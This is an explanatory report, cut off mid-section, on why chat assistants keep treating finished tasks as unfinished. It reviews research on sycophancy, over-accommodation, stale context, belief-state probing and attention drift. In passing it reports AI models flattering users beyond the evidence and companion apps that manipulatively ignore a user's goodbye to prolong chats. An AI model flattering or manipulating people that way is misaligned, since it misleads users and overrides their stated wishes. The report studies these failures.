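# Why Chat Assistants Keep Treating a Finished Task as Unfinished: Sycophancy, Over-Accommodation and Stale Context

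## What the failure looks like, and the background it needs

A chat assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers typed messages with text from a large language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Conversations often run to many turns, and the user's circumstances change along the way. Assistants do not always take these changes into account. For example, an assistant may keep treating a task as unfinished after the user has said it is finished.

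In a constructed example, a user spends six turns drafting a grant application with an assistant, covering the aims, the budget and a paragraph on impact that needs several attempts. The user then writes, "Submitted it an hour ago, all done. What should I cook tonight?" The assistant suggests a fifteen-minute pasta with chickpeas, "so you can get back to the application".

The pasta is fine. The half-sentence after it is wrong, and it could be wrong for different reasons. It may be a case of stale context, meaning information still in the conversation that a later statement has made out of date: the reply draws on a situation that ended an hour ago. It may be over-accommodation, which is fitting a reply to a need the assistant has assumed, beyond what the user asked for or still needs. Nobody asked for a *quick* dinner. Or it may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or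 validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. A show of concern for the user's big project would count if it is there because people tend to like replies of that sort. (When the target is the user's actions, feelings or framing, and not a factual claim, the term is social sycophancy.)

These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone. An assistant that answers "risotto, and your budget table still needs a total" has used stale context without catering to any imagined need. One that answers "something easy, since you must be exhausted" correctly treats the grant as submitted but invents the user's exhaustion. "Risotto, and they would be mad not to fund you" is only flattery. Deleting the six grant-writing turns and sending the last message alone would separate some of the cases. If the assistant still suggests something quick, it is making a general assumption about people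 who ask what to cook, not drawing on the old context.

Sycophancy and treating a finished task as unfinished seem like opposite errors, but they might share a cause. A sycophantic assistant defers to the user too much, while an assistant that ignores "all done" defers too little, because it contradicts the user's plain statement about their own evening. A fix for one error could therefore make the other worse. But if training rewards replies that sound attentive and offer more help, it could produce both flattery and needless concern about an application the user has already finished. The rest of this report examines whether the evidence supports a shared cause.

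### How a reply gets made

By default a language model keeps no running notes on a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model puts together the transcript so far and feeds it all in again. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The text it can read at that moment is its context window. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, write this as

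$$r_{L+1} = \arg\max_r P_\theta(r \mid u_{L+1}, \mathbf{h})$$

where $u_{L+1}$ is the newest user message, $\mathbf{h}$ is the history of $L$ earlier exchanges and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Real assistants usually draw a reply at random from the likely ones instead of taking the single likeliest.) The formula has no term for how things now stand with the user. "All done" simply joins the end of the text, and six turns about the application stay where they were. Some products do trim the history: Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, mention coding tools that summarise early turns once the window fills up. But length triggers that trimming. A change in the user's situation does not.

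The model weighs the earlier text through an operation called attention. For each new token, it computes a score for every token before it, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. It does this many times in parallel in each layer of the network. The newest statement gets no automatic priority, so two words can outweigh pages of aims and budget lines only if the model has learned in training that words like these cancel what came before.

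Gupta and colleagues tested how much irrelevant history hurts by giving models six rounds of one task and then a question from another. After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by about 8% for GPT-4 and 23% for the small model Mistral-7B, relative to the same questions asked with no history. When the final task was judging the sentiment of film reviews, most of the changes were under 3%, so the harm depends a lot on which tasks are paired. These models are also from 2023. Gupta and colleagues propose that, ideally, a reply after a switch of task should not depend on the history at all. That is too strict for the dinner question, where the assistant has to drop one fact about the application and keep the rest. If the user mentioned a nut allergy in the second turn, for example, the recipe should take it into account.

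The assistant wrote much of the old text in such a conversation. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 150 real conversations and had a second model flag replies that were made worse by something carried over from an earlier answer. It flagged 104 of 729 turns, or 14.3%. The most common kind, with 39 cases, was "intent override", where the reply follows the assumptions or task structure of an earlier answer and misses the user's latest instruction. The researchers then replaced the assistant's earlier answers with filler text of the same length and reran the 96 flagged turns of the three main kinds. None showed the fault again. Because they reran only turns that had already failed, some would have succeeded on any second attempt, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall to zero. In the grant example, the paragraphs the assistant drafted may therefore influence the reply at least as much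 as anything the user typed.

### Training, and two tools for looking inside

Developers train an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, after which it can continue a document in almost any voice. Post-training narrows those voices to one persona, usually one that is polite, eager and quick to offer a next step.

Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write example conversations with good replies, and training adjusts the parameters of the model being trained to make those replies more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, including any habits they contain.

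In preference training, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. In the classic version, a separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) then shifts the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. This optimises the assistant for what raters approve of, which is close to what users need but not identical.

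Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

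Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the frozen copy. In the grant example, the chosen reply would be the pasta recipe, and the rejected reply would be the same recipe with "so you can get back to the application" added.

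Researchers also study what happens inside the model between input and output. As a model reads, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. Whatever that activity encodes about the user is called the user model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of those numbers with a cut-off. Researchers fit it on examples whose labels they know, such as conversations with an open task and conversations with a finished one. If the probe also works on new conversations, the internal activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers usually check whether it does by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the internal activity while the model runs and watching whether the replies change. The direction could be the average difference in activity between "finished" and "open" conversations.

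### Two older meanings of "accommodation"

"Accommodation" had two technical meanings before chatbots. The social psychologist Howard Giles used it for the way people adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2026) measured this in sixteen models by having each one write turns in place of a speaker in existing dialogues and comparing them with what the person had written. Across 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection, the models reused the other speaker's words significantly more than the human had in 79% of cases, and matched the length of the other speaker's turn more closely in 62.5%. Post-trained models mostly did this less than their pre-trained versions, although they repeated names from the previous turn more. So at least one kind of over-accommodation exists before any preference training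 and mostly shrinks afterwards. This is a reason not to blame preference training for everything that looks like eagerness to fit in, although matching someone's style is very different from making assumptions about their evening.

Philosophers of language use "accommodation" differently. Robert Stalnaker described conversation as resting on a common ground, the things that the participants take for granted together. David Lewis, in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979), pointed out how easily the common ground changes. If someone says "I have to collect my sister from the airport" and nobody objects, everyone then takes it for granted that the speaker has a sister. Lewis calls accepting such a presupposition accommodation. On this account, "all done" takes the application off the list of open tasks. "So you can get back to the application" presupposes that it is still on the list, and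 if the user doesn't object, it goes back on by Lewis's rule. In over-accommodation, as defined above, the assistant acts on an assumption that the user never made, which differs from both senses but is closer to Lewis's.

### Direct evidence on finished tasks

Complaints about this failure are easy to find. In *LLM keeps trying to do something you told it not to*, posted on a forum for the customer-service software Zendesk, Zach16 (2025) describes building an app with a model that kept trying to fix a problem already reported as resolved. In *Agent keeps checking on old tasks*, a user of the coding platform Replit reports an agent that interrupts its current work to recheck the same six completed jobs. Posts like these show that the failure happens, but not how often.

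As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to test the full grant example, where a user declares a task finished and asks about something unrelated in the same message. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to testing the first half.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models let an exchange end. In one set of cases the user closes with a phrase such as "got it", in another the user cancels with "never mind", and the model passes if its next turn acknowledges this or moves on. Seven models passed 75.2% of the closings and 83.6% of the cancellations. In 81% of the failed closings, the model kept explaining. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed at least 90% in every set, while Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, passed only 20% of the cancellations in one of them. A decent model can therefore let a simple exchange end, but "got it" in these cases closes only a question and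 its answer, so the test doesn't cover the end of a project that has filled the transcript.

The other benchmark, *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), uses longer conversations. It tested sixteen models at 191 moments, mostly eight to ten turns in, where a simulated user signals that the task is complete. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 37.2%, but a pass requires a new and useful suggestion that builds on some earlier detail, so a simple "good luck" counts as a failure. The types of failure are more relevant here. Among 1,079 failed replies from eight of the models, 45% restated or reformatted the finished work, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 69%. That comes to roughly a quarter of all GPT-5.5's replies at these moments. This is still only a loose measure of the grant failure, since a reply can recite a finished document and still treat it as finished. One small model, for example,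 went through the contents of a one-page summary again and then correctly called it ready to send.

The scoring can also reward something close to the fault. When a user said the paperwork for an art installation was final and mentioned loading the car, GPT-5.5 replied with an eleven-item checklist and passed. People may well want this. In a separate comparison, raters preferred replies from a model that had seen the scoring criteria over its ordinary replies in 80% of 144 choices. However, there were only eight raters and one model, and the buttons were labeled "more helpful and proactive", which favors proactive replies. Mentioning a finished task can still be useful. For example, the pasta reply could reasonably have included "Check that the funder sent a receipt".

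Harfi and colleagues conclude that their result does not reduce to sycophancy, because the share of empty pleasantries among a model's failures did not predict its score ($r = -0.23$). But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.88 to 0.56, so this correlation does little to settle the question.

Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, show a more extreme version. In the experiment behind *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a scripted user said goodbye, and coders found six tactics in the apps' replies, one of which was to carry on as though the user hadn't said it. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that asked another question at every natural stopping point. But a company that sells companionship has a commercial reason to prolong a chat, so this behaviour may come from product design, in which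 case it is weak evidence about an assistant that was supposed to be helping with a form.

*Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) covers the second half of the example, the change of subject. It spliced unrelated conversations together and asked ten models, turn by turn, whether the user had changed topic and which earlier turns still mattered. In one collection, Llama 3.1 8B listed old turns as relevant at 88% of the topic changes, even when a phrase announced the change, while GPT-4o almost never did. In a collection of personal chats, the reasoning model o3 listed old turns as relevant at 31% of changes without such a phrase and 18% with one. These are older models, and picking out relevant turns on request is a different task from writing a reply about dinner.

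Research on outdated facts about users mostly doesn't cover a user announcing that a task is finished. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which something the user says later implicitly invalidates something said earlier, and the best model answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly. It deliberately excludes cases in which the user announces the change, so "all done" could not have appeared. The most similar failures that do involve an announcement are stale binding, where a model answers with an old value after the user has given a new one, and revocation inertia, where it keeps carrying out an instruction the user has withdrawn. A user who says "all done" only reports a fact, without giving a new value or withdrawing an instruction, so the assistant has to work out what no longer applies.

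## How an assistant keeps track of a user's situation

Before large language models, programs that booked restaurants or train tickets by chat kept explicit notes. Engineers drew up a list of slots, such as area, price range and number of guests, and the program stored a current value for each one. Researchers call this record the belief state, and the job of keeping it up to date dialogue state tracking. After each user message $u_t$, the program worked out a new state from the old one,

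$$B_t = \text{update}(B_{t-1}, u_t)$$

and then searched its database and replied on the basis of $B_t$. If the user moved a dinner from Friday to Saturday, "Saturday" replaced "Friday" in the record.

A language model keeps no such record, apart from the saved memory that some products carry between chats. It acts directly on the transcript. The grant conversation shows the difference:

| The user writes | Belief state afterwards | What a language model works from |
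|---|---|---|
| "Help me draft a grant application." | application: drafting | this message |
| "Back from lunch, which took ages with my nut allergy. Now the budget." | application: drafting; diet: no nuts | both messages and the first reply |
| "Submitted it an hour ago, all done. What should I cook tonight?" | application: submitted; diet: no nuts; request: dinner recipe | all seven messages and all six replies |

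By the last row, nothing in the belief state indicates that the application is still in progress, so an older system could hardly have sent the user back to it. But that system would have needed a slot for the application, a slot for diet, and a rule that "all done" changes only the application slot. Engineers can define these in advance for hotel bookings, but not for an assistant that people consult about anything.

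### How users spread their situation over several turns

An assistant can't avoid this problem by reading only the newest message, because people rarely repeat what they have already said. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, measured this in two sets of real conversations: 670 from a commercial research collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection of chats between people in many countries and various models. The study used simple word rules to search each user message for nine kinds of information, including budget, location, time, corrections and requests for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind had come up earlier but was missing from the final message. In conversations with five or more user turns, the share was over 70% in both sets. The final message also introduced a new kind of information in 17.9%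 and 19.3% of conversations, respectively.

Tannenbaum also found that the final message contained a median of about 36% of the distinct content words the user had typed. The figure is low mostly because final messages are short, since an equally long random sample of the user's words would have contained nearly as many.

The study defines the state of a request after $t$ messages as

$$S_t = \bigcup_{i=1}^{t} D_i$$

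where $D_i$ is the set of kinds that the rules find in message $i$. A union can only grow. If a user names a budget and later drops it, the budget stays in $S_t$, and none of the nine kinds covers finishing a task. The results therefore give a good reason to keep old turns, but they don't reveal how often those turns contain something that has expired. Tannenbaum didn't compare replies with and without the history either.

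### Looking for a belief state inside the model

A model might still build something like a belief state in its internal activity as it reads. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, searched for such a state in eight open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. They have 7 to 72 billion parameters and date from early 2025 or before, so they are well behind the current frontier.

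The dialogues came from two collections with labels for what the user currently wants. MultiWOZ covers a visitor's errands in a city, such as finding a hotel or a restaurant, and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) covers 45 services. At each turn, the model had to write a database query, such as a restaurant search with an area and a price range. Dokme and Heck use the term "decision site" for the last position in the text before the model starts writing.

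Linear probes at the decision site recovered the outline of the user's request fairly well. On MultiWOZ, they identified the active domain (hotel, restaurant and so on) with an F1 score between .926 and .976. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The probes scored .752 to .808 at identifying which slots the user had constrained, and .662 to .802 at identifying what information the user had asked for.

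Probes usually failed to recover exact values at the decision site, however. Dokme and Heck tested them on 3,255 cases in which the user had stated a value three turns before that site. Depending on the model, the probes were right 96.1% to 99.3% of the time at the words where the user had stated the value, but only 18.2% to 31.3% of the time at the decision site.

Part of this gap is unsurprising. The activity at the word "Italian" encodes "Italian", and in these models later text cannot change the activity at an earlier position. The low scores at the decision site are more informative, because a model could gather all the current values there before acting. Instead, it seems to retrieve a value when the query reaches the slot that needs it. When Dokme and Heck appended the slot's name to the text, the same kind of probe recovered the value at that position 61.8% to 94.2% of the time.

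If the grant conversation works in a similar way, the model's activity just before the reply may encode that the application is a current topic. Whether the user is still drafting it or has submitted it would remain encoded at the turns where the user said so, until the reply reaches a phrase that depends on it. In the pasta reply, that phrase comes at the end.

Dokme and Heck then examined 304 SGD events in which the user replaced one value with another. In a two-way choice between the values, probes identified the old value at its mention 86.8% to 89.8% of the time and the new value at its mention 88.5% to 94.1% of the time. At the decision site, a probe for which value was current scored 47.7% to 57.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

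The models may still have been able to identify which value applied. In a further test, two dialogues contained the same pair of values and differed only in a closing phrase that settled which one applied. A model passed if it chose correctly in both. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model passed 72.1% of these pairs, so the information must have been available to it in some form that the probe didn't detect. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model passed 2.7% and usually chose the same value in both dialogues, regardless of the closing phrase.

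### Masking the old statement

To check whether the models used this information, Dokme and Heck also intervened on them, mainly by masking, which stops every later position in the text from attending to a chosen stretch of words. Masking the words in which the user had stated a value cut the rate of correct choices from 47.3–60.5% to 20.2–23.9%. Masking equally long stretches elsewhere changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models were therefore still relying on the user's original words several turns later.

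To see what happens when those words go out of date, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues for each model. Both dialogues in a pair mention the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the same places, and only the closing phrase determines whether $v_1$ still applies or $v_2$ has replaced it. They measured the model's preference for $v_1$ as

$$z = \log P(v_1) - \log P(v_2)$$

and checked how far $z$ moved when they masked the mention of $v_1$. While $v_1$ was current, the change was −14.66 on average across the eight models. After $v_2$ had replaced it, the change was −6.31. If these are natural logarithms, the outdated mention was still multiplying the odds of the old value by about 550.

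The factor of 550 is less alarming than it sounds, because masking the only mention of a value should make that value less likely in any case, and 550 times a tiny chance can still be a tiny chance. Comparing the two figures is more useful, because it shows that in all eight models the closing phrase weakened the influence of the old mention without removing it.

Simulated bookings provide better evidence that old mentions cause mistakes. Where the user had given both an old and a new value, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model searched with the old one in 29 of 753 cases, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did so in 121 of 884. Masking the outdated mention corrected 17 of the 29 errors and 47 of the 121, while masking unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. When the query was already right, masking the outdated mention almost never made it wrong (2 of 692 cases for Qwen and 9 of 702 for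 Llama). Hiding outdated text was thus nearly always safe, but the dataset's labels identified which text was outdated, and an ordinary chat doesn't have such labels. These errors were also rare in most of the other models, with 5 to 9 cases in each of four models over 3,000 simulated bookings.

The influence of an update also changes as the conversation goes on. Right after the user gave a new value, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models showed no detectable difference, and the other four (Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and both OLMo models) depended more on the old mention. One possible reason is attention drift, in which attention to a statement weakens as more text follows it. But Dokme and Heck warn against concluding that the models went back to the old value, because they masked only the original mentions and any later restatement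 of the new value stayed visible. The sample also shrank from 727 events to 334, since many dialogues ended before the fourth turn.

Restatements may matter for the grant example. In a booking, the new value often comes up again, for instance when the system confirms it, but a user who has submitted a grant application may mention it only once, briefly, before changing the subject.

### Append, select, deploy

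Dokme and Heck summarise their account as "append, select, deploy". The model adds new information without erasing the old (append). It then has to work out which value applies now (select) and use that value in what it writes (deploy). Their title compares a model that has the relevant information and still goes wrong to a lost traveller with a map.

Dokme and Heck examined constraints that were missing from queries even though the user still wanted them. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model left out 687 such constraints. Of these, 28.7% were failures at the deploy step, meaning that the probe detected the slot and the model did not prefer a wrong value when prompted with the slot's name, but the query still omitted the constraint. The model clearly favoured a wrong value in only 5.5%. In most of the remaining cases, the probe did not detect the slot or gave an unclear signal. Adding only the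 missing slot's name to the query led the model to fill in the right value in 93.4% of the deploy-step failures, compared with 13.2% of the cases where it favoured a wrong value. The method partly produces this difference, because the diagnosis also involved giving the model the slot's name.

These errors were omissions, whereas the pasta reply adds something that should not be there, but the distinction between selecting and deploying still applies. The model may have treated the application as still open, which would be a failure to select. Or its activity may have favoured "submitted" but the model still produced a stock phrase about getting back to work, which would be a failure to deploy. Asking the model at that point whether the user has submitted the application would help tell these apart. A correct answer would suggest a failure to deploy.

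### Correcting the query from outside

Dokme and Heck used these findings to build the State–Action Controller, which corrects the model's queries without changing the model. The model drafts a query, and a probe at the decision site estimates the probability that each slot is active. The controller adds a missing slot if the probability is above .70 and proposes deleting one if it is below .50. It takes each slot's value from the user's latest explicit statement, and it blocks a deletion if the user's latest statement about the slot still supports including the slot.

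They compared it with four alternatives on 1,000 simulated bookings for each of five models:

| Method | Bookings that succeeded | Queries exactly right | Correct drafts left correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.2% | 31.8% | 100% |
| Same model writes out the full belief state first | 32.8% | 35.3% | 50.3% |
| Separately trained belief-state tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| State–Action Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% |
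| Query built from the true state | 42.3% | 98.3% | – |

The controller nearly doubled the share of correct queries and added only 5 to 7 milliseconds per decision on the two models where Dokme and Heck timed it. Having an assistant summarise the situation before each reply may be a risky way to fix stale context. As the row for writing out the full state shows, that method spoiled about half of the queries that had been right to begin with, and ten worked examples in the prompt barely helped. But these were small models, and a stronger one might write much better summaries. Much of the problem also lies elsewhere, since even nearly perfect queries led to success in only 42.3% of bookings (last row).

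The controller would not transfer easily to the grant conversation. It needs a fixed list of slots, thousands of labelled dialogues to fit the probe, and a single active domain. It was also weakest where the stale-context problem is hardest, restoring 83.3% of the constraints lost at the deploy step but only 13.1% of those where the model favoured a wrong value. It replaces an existing value only when the user gives a different one along with a recognised cue, and "all done" gives no new value. Unless someone wrote a rule for such phrases, the safeguard against deletions might even protect the application from removal, because six turns of explicit statements support it.

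### What models encode about the user

A user's situation includes more than a booking request, and other researchers have studied how chat models represent the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, fitted linear probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations in which language models played users of each type. On held-out synthetic conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

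They then edited the user model by steering. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and generated two replies to each, steering the attribute in opposite directions. GPT-4 judged which reply went with which setting and was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, against 50% by chance. Some edits changed the substance of the replies. After an edit towards low socioeconomic status, the model replied that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered direct flights before.

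Nineteen people also used the chatbot with a dashboard that showed these inferences live. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The model classified one man as a woman and kept suggesting dresses to him. So the probe accurately reflected the model's inference, even though that inference was wrong. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found similar user models in several other open-weight chatbots.

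In the dashboard study, accuracy rose as the conversation went on. This is expected for attributes that stay the same, such as age, because each message adds evidence. But when a task ends, all the earlier messages become evidence for the wrong answer, so good results on stable attributes are only weak evidence that a user model tracks changes.

A linear probe can detect only the attribute that researchers fitted it for. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) replaces the probe with a decoder that answers questions in ordinary language. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. In a typical training example, the original model gets a hidden instruction such as "be a pirate", followed by a user's question. The decoder receives the model's internal activity from the question alone and learns to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". Researchers can also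 use the decoder to edit the original model, adjusting the model until the decoder gives the desired answer.

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce applied this method to user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). Their training data covered 80 kinds of attribute, including employment status, marital status and how often someone exercises. They judged the decoder's readings against the model's "revealed belief", the assumption that shows in its replies to follow-up questions, and not only against the truth about the user. For example, a model that answers "Where can I renew my driver's licence?" with an office in Tokyo is assuming that the user lives in Japan.

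On real PRISM conversations, using Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the decoder reached 47%, while asking directly reached 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. A model's answer about its user can therefore be a poor guide to the assumptions behind its other replies. In the test suggested above for the pasta reply, a correct answer about the application would be useful evidence, but it would not prove that the model had treated the application as finished while writing about dinner.

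Choi and colleagues also tried to change the model's assumptions about the user's gender, country, occupation and religion. Editing with a decoder that used all the model's layers shifted replies towards the new value for most of the pairs they tried. A decoder that used a single middle layer read attributes about as well but had little effect on replies. In a separate test, they raised the activity of 14 neurons they had linked to France, and the model became more likely to give France as the user's country in a made-up biography.

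Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, used the same kind of data but limited the decoder to 16 active concepts per token so that people could inspect what it relied on. The decoder did about as well as LatentQA on gender and age, two attributes left out of this part of its training. The concepts were sometimes odd, as when a male user asked about hormonal imbalances and the relevant ones were the names Jeff and Luis.

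### Has anyone decoded "still working on it"?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have decoded whether a user is still working on something. Work on user models mostly covers lasting attributes. Employment and marital status can change, but the experiments didn't have users announce a change partway through. The probes for active slots in *Lost with a Map* come closest, since a slot can become active or inactive during a conversation, but they cover only bookings.

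Two other studies have decoded progress on a task, though the task was the model's own. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes estimated how far a model had got through its written reasoning, but the signal weakened as the reasoning grew longer. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) looked for a similar signal in models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One probe tracked progress almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit). But its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the instruction, so it was probably tracking the scene rather than the task. Retraining the probe with swapped instructions as counterexamples made its output depend on the instruction, but the fit became much looser ($R^2 = 0.33$).

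A probe for finished tasks could go wrong in the same way, for example by detecting the words "all done" wherever they appear. To rule this out, researchers would need pairs of conversations with nearly the same wording in which the application's status differs. For example, one user could say "the application is all done" and another "the budget table is all done", which leaves the application open.

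*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that separate statements it represents as factual from those it represents as non-factual. Some statements flipped within a few turns, even when the researchers only replayed a script written by a different model. If a direction for "finished" were equally unstable, a probe fitted on short chats could be wrong after six turns of grant writing, so researchers would need to test it on conversations of that length.

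## Why an older statement can override a newer one

In the masking experiments, an outdated statement kept affecting the model's choice after a newer one had replaced it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *When Context Changes*. They studied stale binding, an error in which the model returns an old value of the right variable, such as answering "gluten-free" after the user has switched to Mediterranean food. Answering "jazz" would be a different error, because jazz belongs to another variable.

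In the grant conversation, the variable would be the application's status, which changes from "drafting" to "submitted". The comparison is imperfect because the user never states "drafting", which is only implied by six turns of work, and the last question is about dinner, not the status.

### Repeated updates and long contexts

Guo and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-7B on a simple overwrite task. They gave it lists in which one variable received a new value several times, with unrelated lines in between, and asked for the latest value. The lists had 20, 40 or 80 lines and two, four or eight old values, with 100 prompts for each combination. The model got 333 of the 900 prompts wrong. In 331 of those, it gave an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it gave a value from elsewhere in the list.

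The model was nearly perfect on equally long lists without the repeated updates, so length alone did not cause these errors. Longer lists did lead to more errors when they contained old values. With two old values, accuracy fell from 91% on 20-line lists to 70% on 80-line lists. With eight, it fell from 51% to 38%.

Larger models needed more updates before they failed. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o made 7 errors on 50 prompts and Qwen2.5-72B made 11, and in every error the model returned an old value. Neither model made errors on matched lists without updates. In a harder test with 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length before answering, got all 36 right. Strong reasoning models can therefore handle far more plain updates than an ordinary chat would contain.

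*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) found the same type of error in three small open models. When the values were words, such as moods or occupations, 2,007 of 2,009 wrong answers were overwritten values. Compressing the models' parameters to 4 bits, a common way to run them cheaply, raised the share of all trials answered with an old value from 21.5% to 24.6%, but barely changed how far back the old value came from. An assistant might therefore make this mistake slightly more often when it is compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

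The format of a test also affects whether stale binding shows up. On preference questions from another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 70% correctly whether it wrote its own answer or picked from a list. But old values made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote its own answers, as an assistant does when chatting about dinner, and only 29.4% in multiple choice.

### Frontier models on long logs

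Reasoning models often failed when each update depended on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs for a warehouse and a software-release system, each with 16 slots that hold one item each. Each log lists 2,048 operations. An operation moves items between two, three or four slots, but only takes effect if it is marked as committed and belongs to the production branch. The model has to name the item in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18 of 40. When the prompt gave the final contents of the slots instead of the log, both models were right on all 40.

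The models could therefore read the current state easily but often failed to reconstruct it. These failures are only weak evidence of stale binding. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the output limit without answering. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but after hundreds of moves among 16 slots, nearly every item has probably been in every slot. One of Opus's published answers traces the item backwards correctly through 210 moves, then misreads a single operation. That looks more like an error in a long calculation than a tendency to favor old information.

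Another of their tests is closer to ordinary use. In 24 booking and scheduling scenarios, requirements change or someone withdraws them, and the model must choose the best action. Four reasoning models each did so on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts that contained the full history. The remaining responses were unusable or cut off, so no usable response acted on an outdated requirement. The prompts explained exactly how updates and withdrawals worked, which a chat does not. Even so, the results are some evidence against stale binding as the main explanation when a strong model makes the grant mistake.

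### Is the new value lost?

The evidence on what happens inside models comes from smaller open ones and relies mostly on the core of CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory), a benchmark Guo and colleagues built. The core contains 1,200 synthetic dialogues in which a user changes a preference about music, meals or learning style one to six times, then asks for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 471 dialogues and an old one in 589.

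To check whether the model had lost the new value, the researchers fitted a linear probe to its final-layer activity just before the answer. The probe chose among 21 possible values. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% with shuffled labels. After an adjustment for prompt length, the probe's probability was about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the new value was slightly harder to read but still present.

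This seems to conflict with Dokme and Heck, whose probe did little better than chance at identifying which of two values was current. Timing probably explains the difference. A CICM question names the variable, and the probe reads the model's activity just before it answers. When the model starts a booking query, it has not yet reached any particular slot, and Dokme and Heck's probes also improved a lot once the text named a slot. Guo and colleagues place the failure at the select step of their append, select and deploy scheme. However, the model may not use the information that a probe can read.

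### Attention to old values

Attention runs through many parallel units called heads. Each head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at every earlier position, and a closer match gives a higher score. Guo and colleagues added up the attention that went to the old values ($A_{\text{old}}$) and to the current one ($A_{\text{current}}$) just before the answer, and calculated the old-value share:

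$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

If 6% of a head's attention goes to old values and 2% to the current one, the old values' share of that combined attention is 75%. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. The researchers call this preference for old values "attention drift", a narrower use of the term than the earlier one, which meant a general weakening of attention over distance.

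Llama's gap was only 1.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.8), so it may be zero. Some of Qwen's gap may come from the dialogues. Those it failed tended to contain several old values or mention one late, which automatically raises the share of attention on old values, and the researchers adjusted only for length. In a further comparison, a conflicting update shifted attention towards old values in five models even when they answered correctly, so this shift is common and often harmless.

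A correlation of this kind can't establish that attention causes the errors, so Guo and colleagues also intervened on the model. They took 120 prompts that Qwen had failed in the overwrite task and made a version of each that it got right. The new version had the same values in the same places, but the earlier lines named other variables, so the old values were no longer candidates. The researchers then copied parts of the internal activity from the successful run into the failed one. With $g$ as the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one, they measured recovery as

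$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

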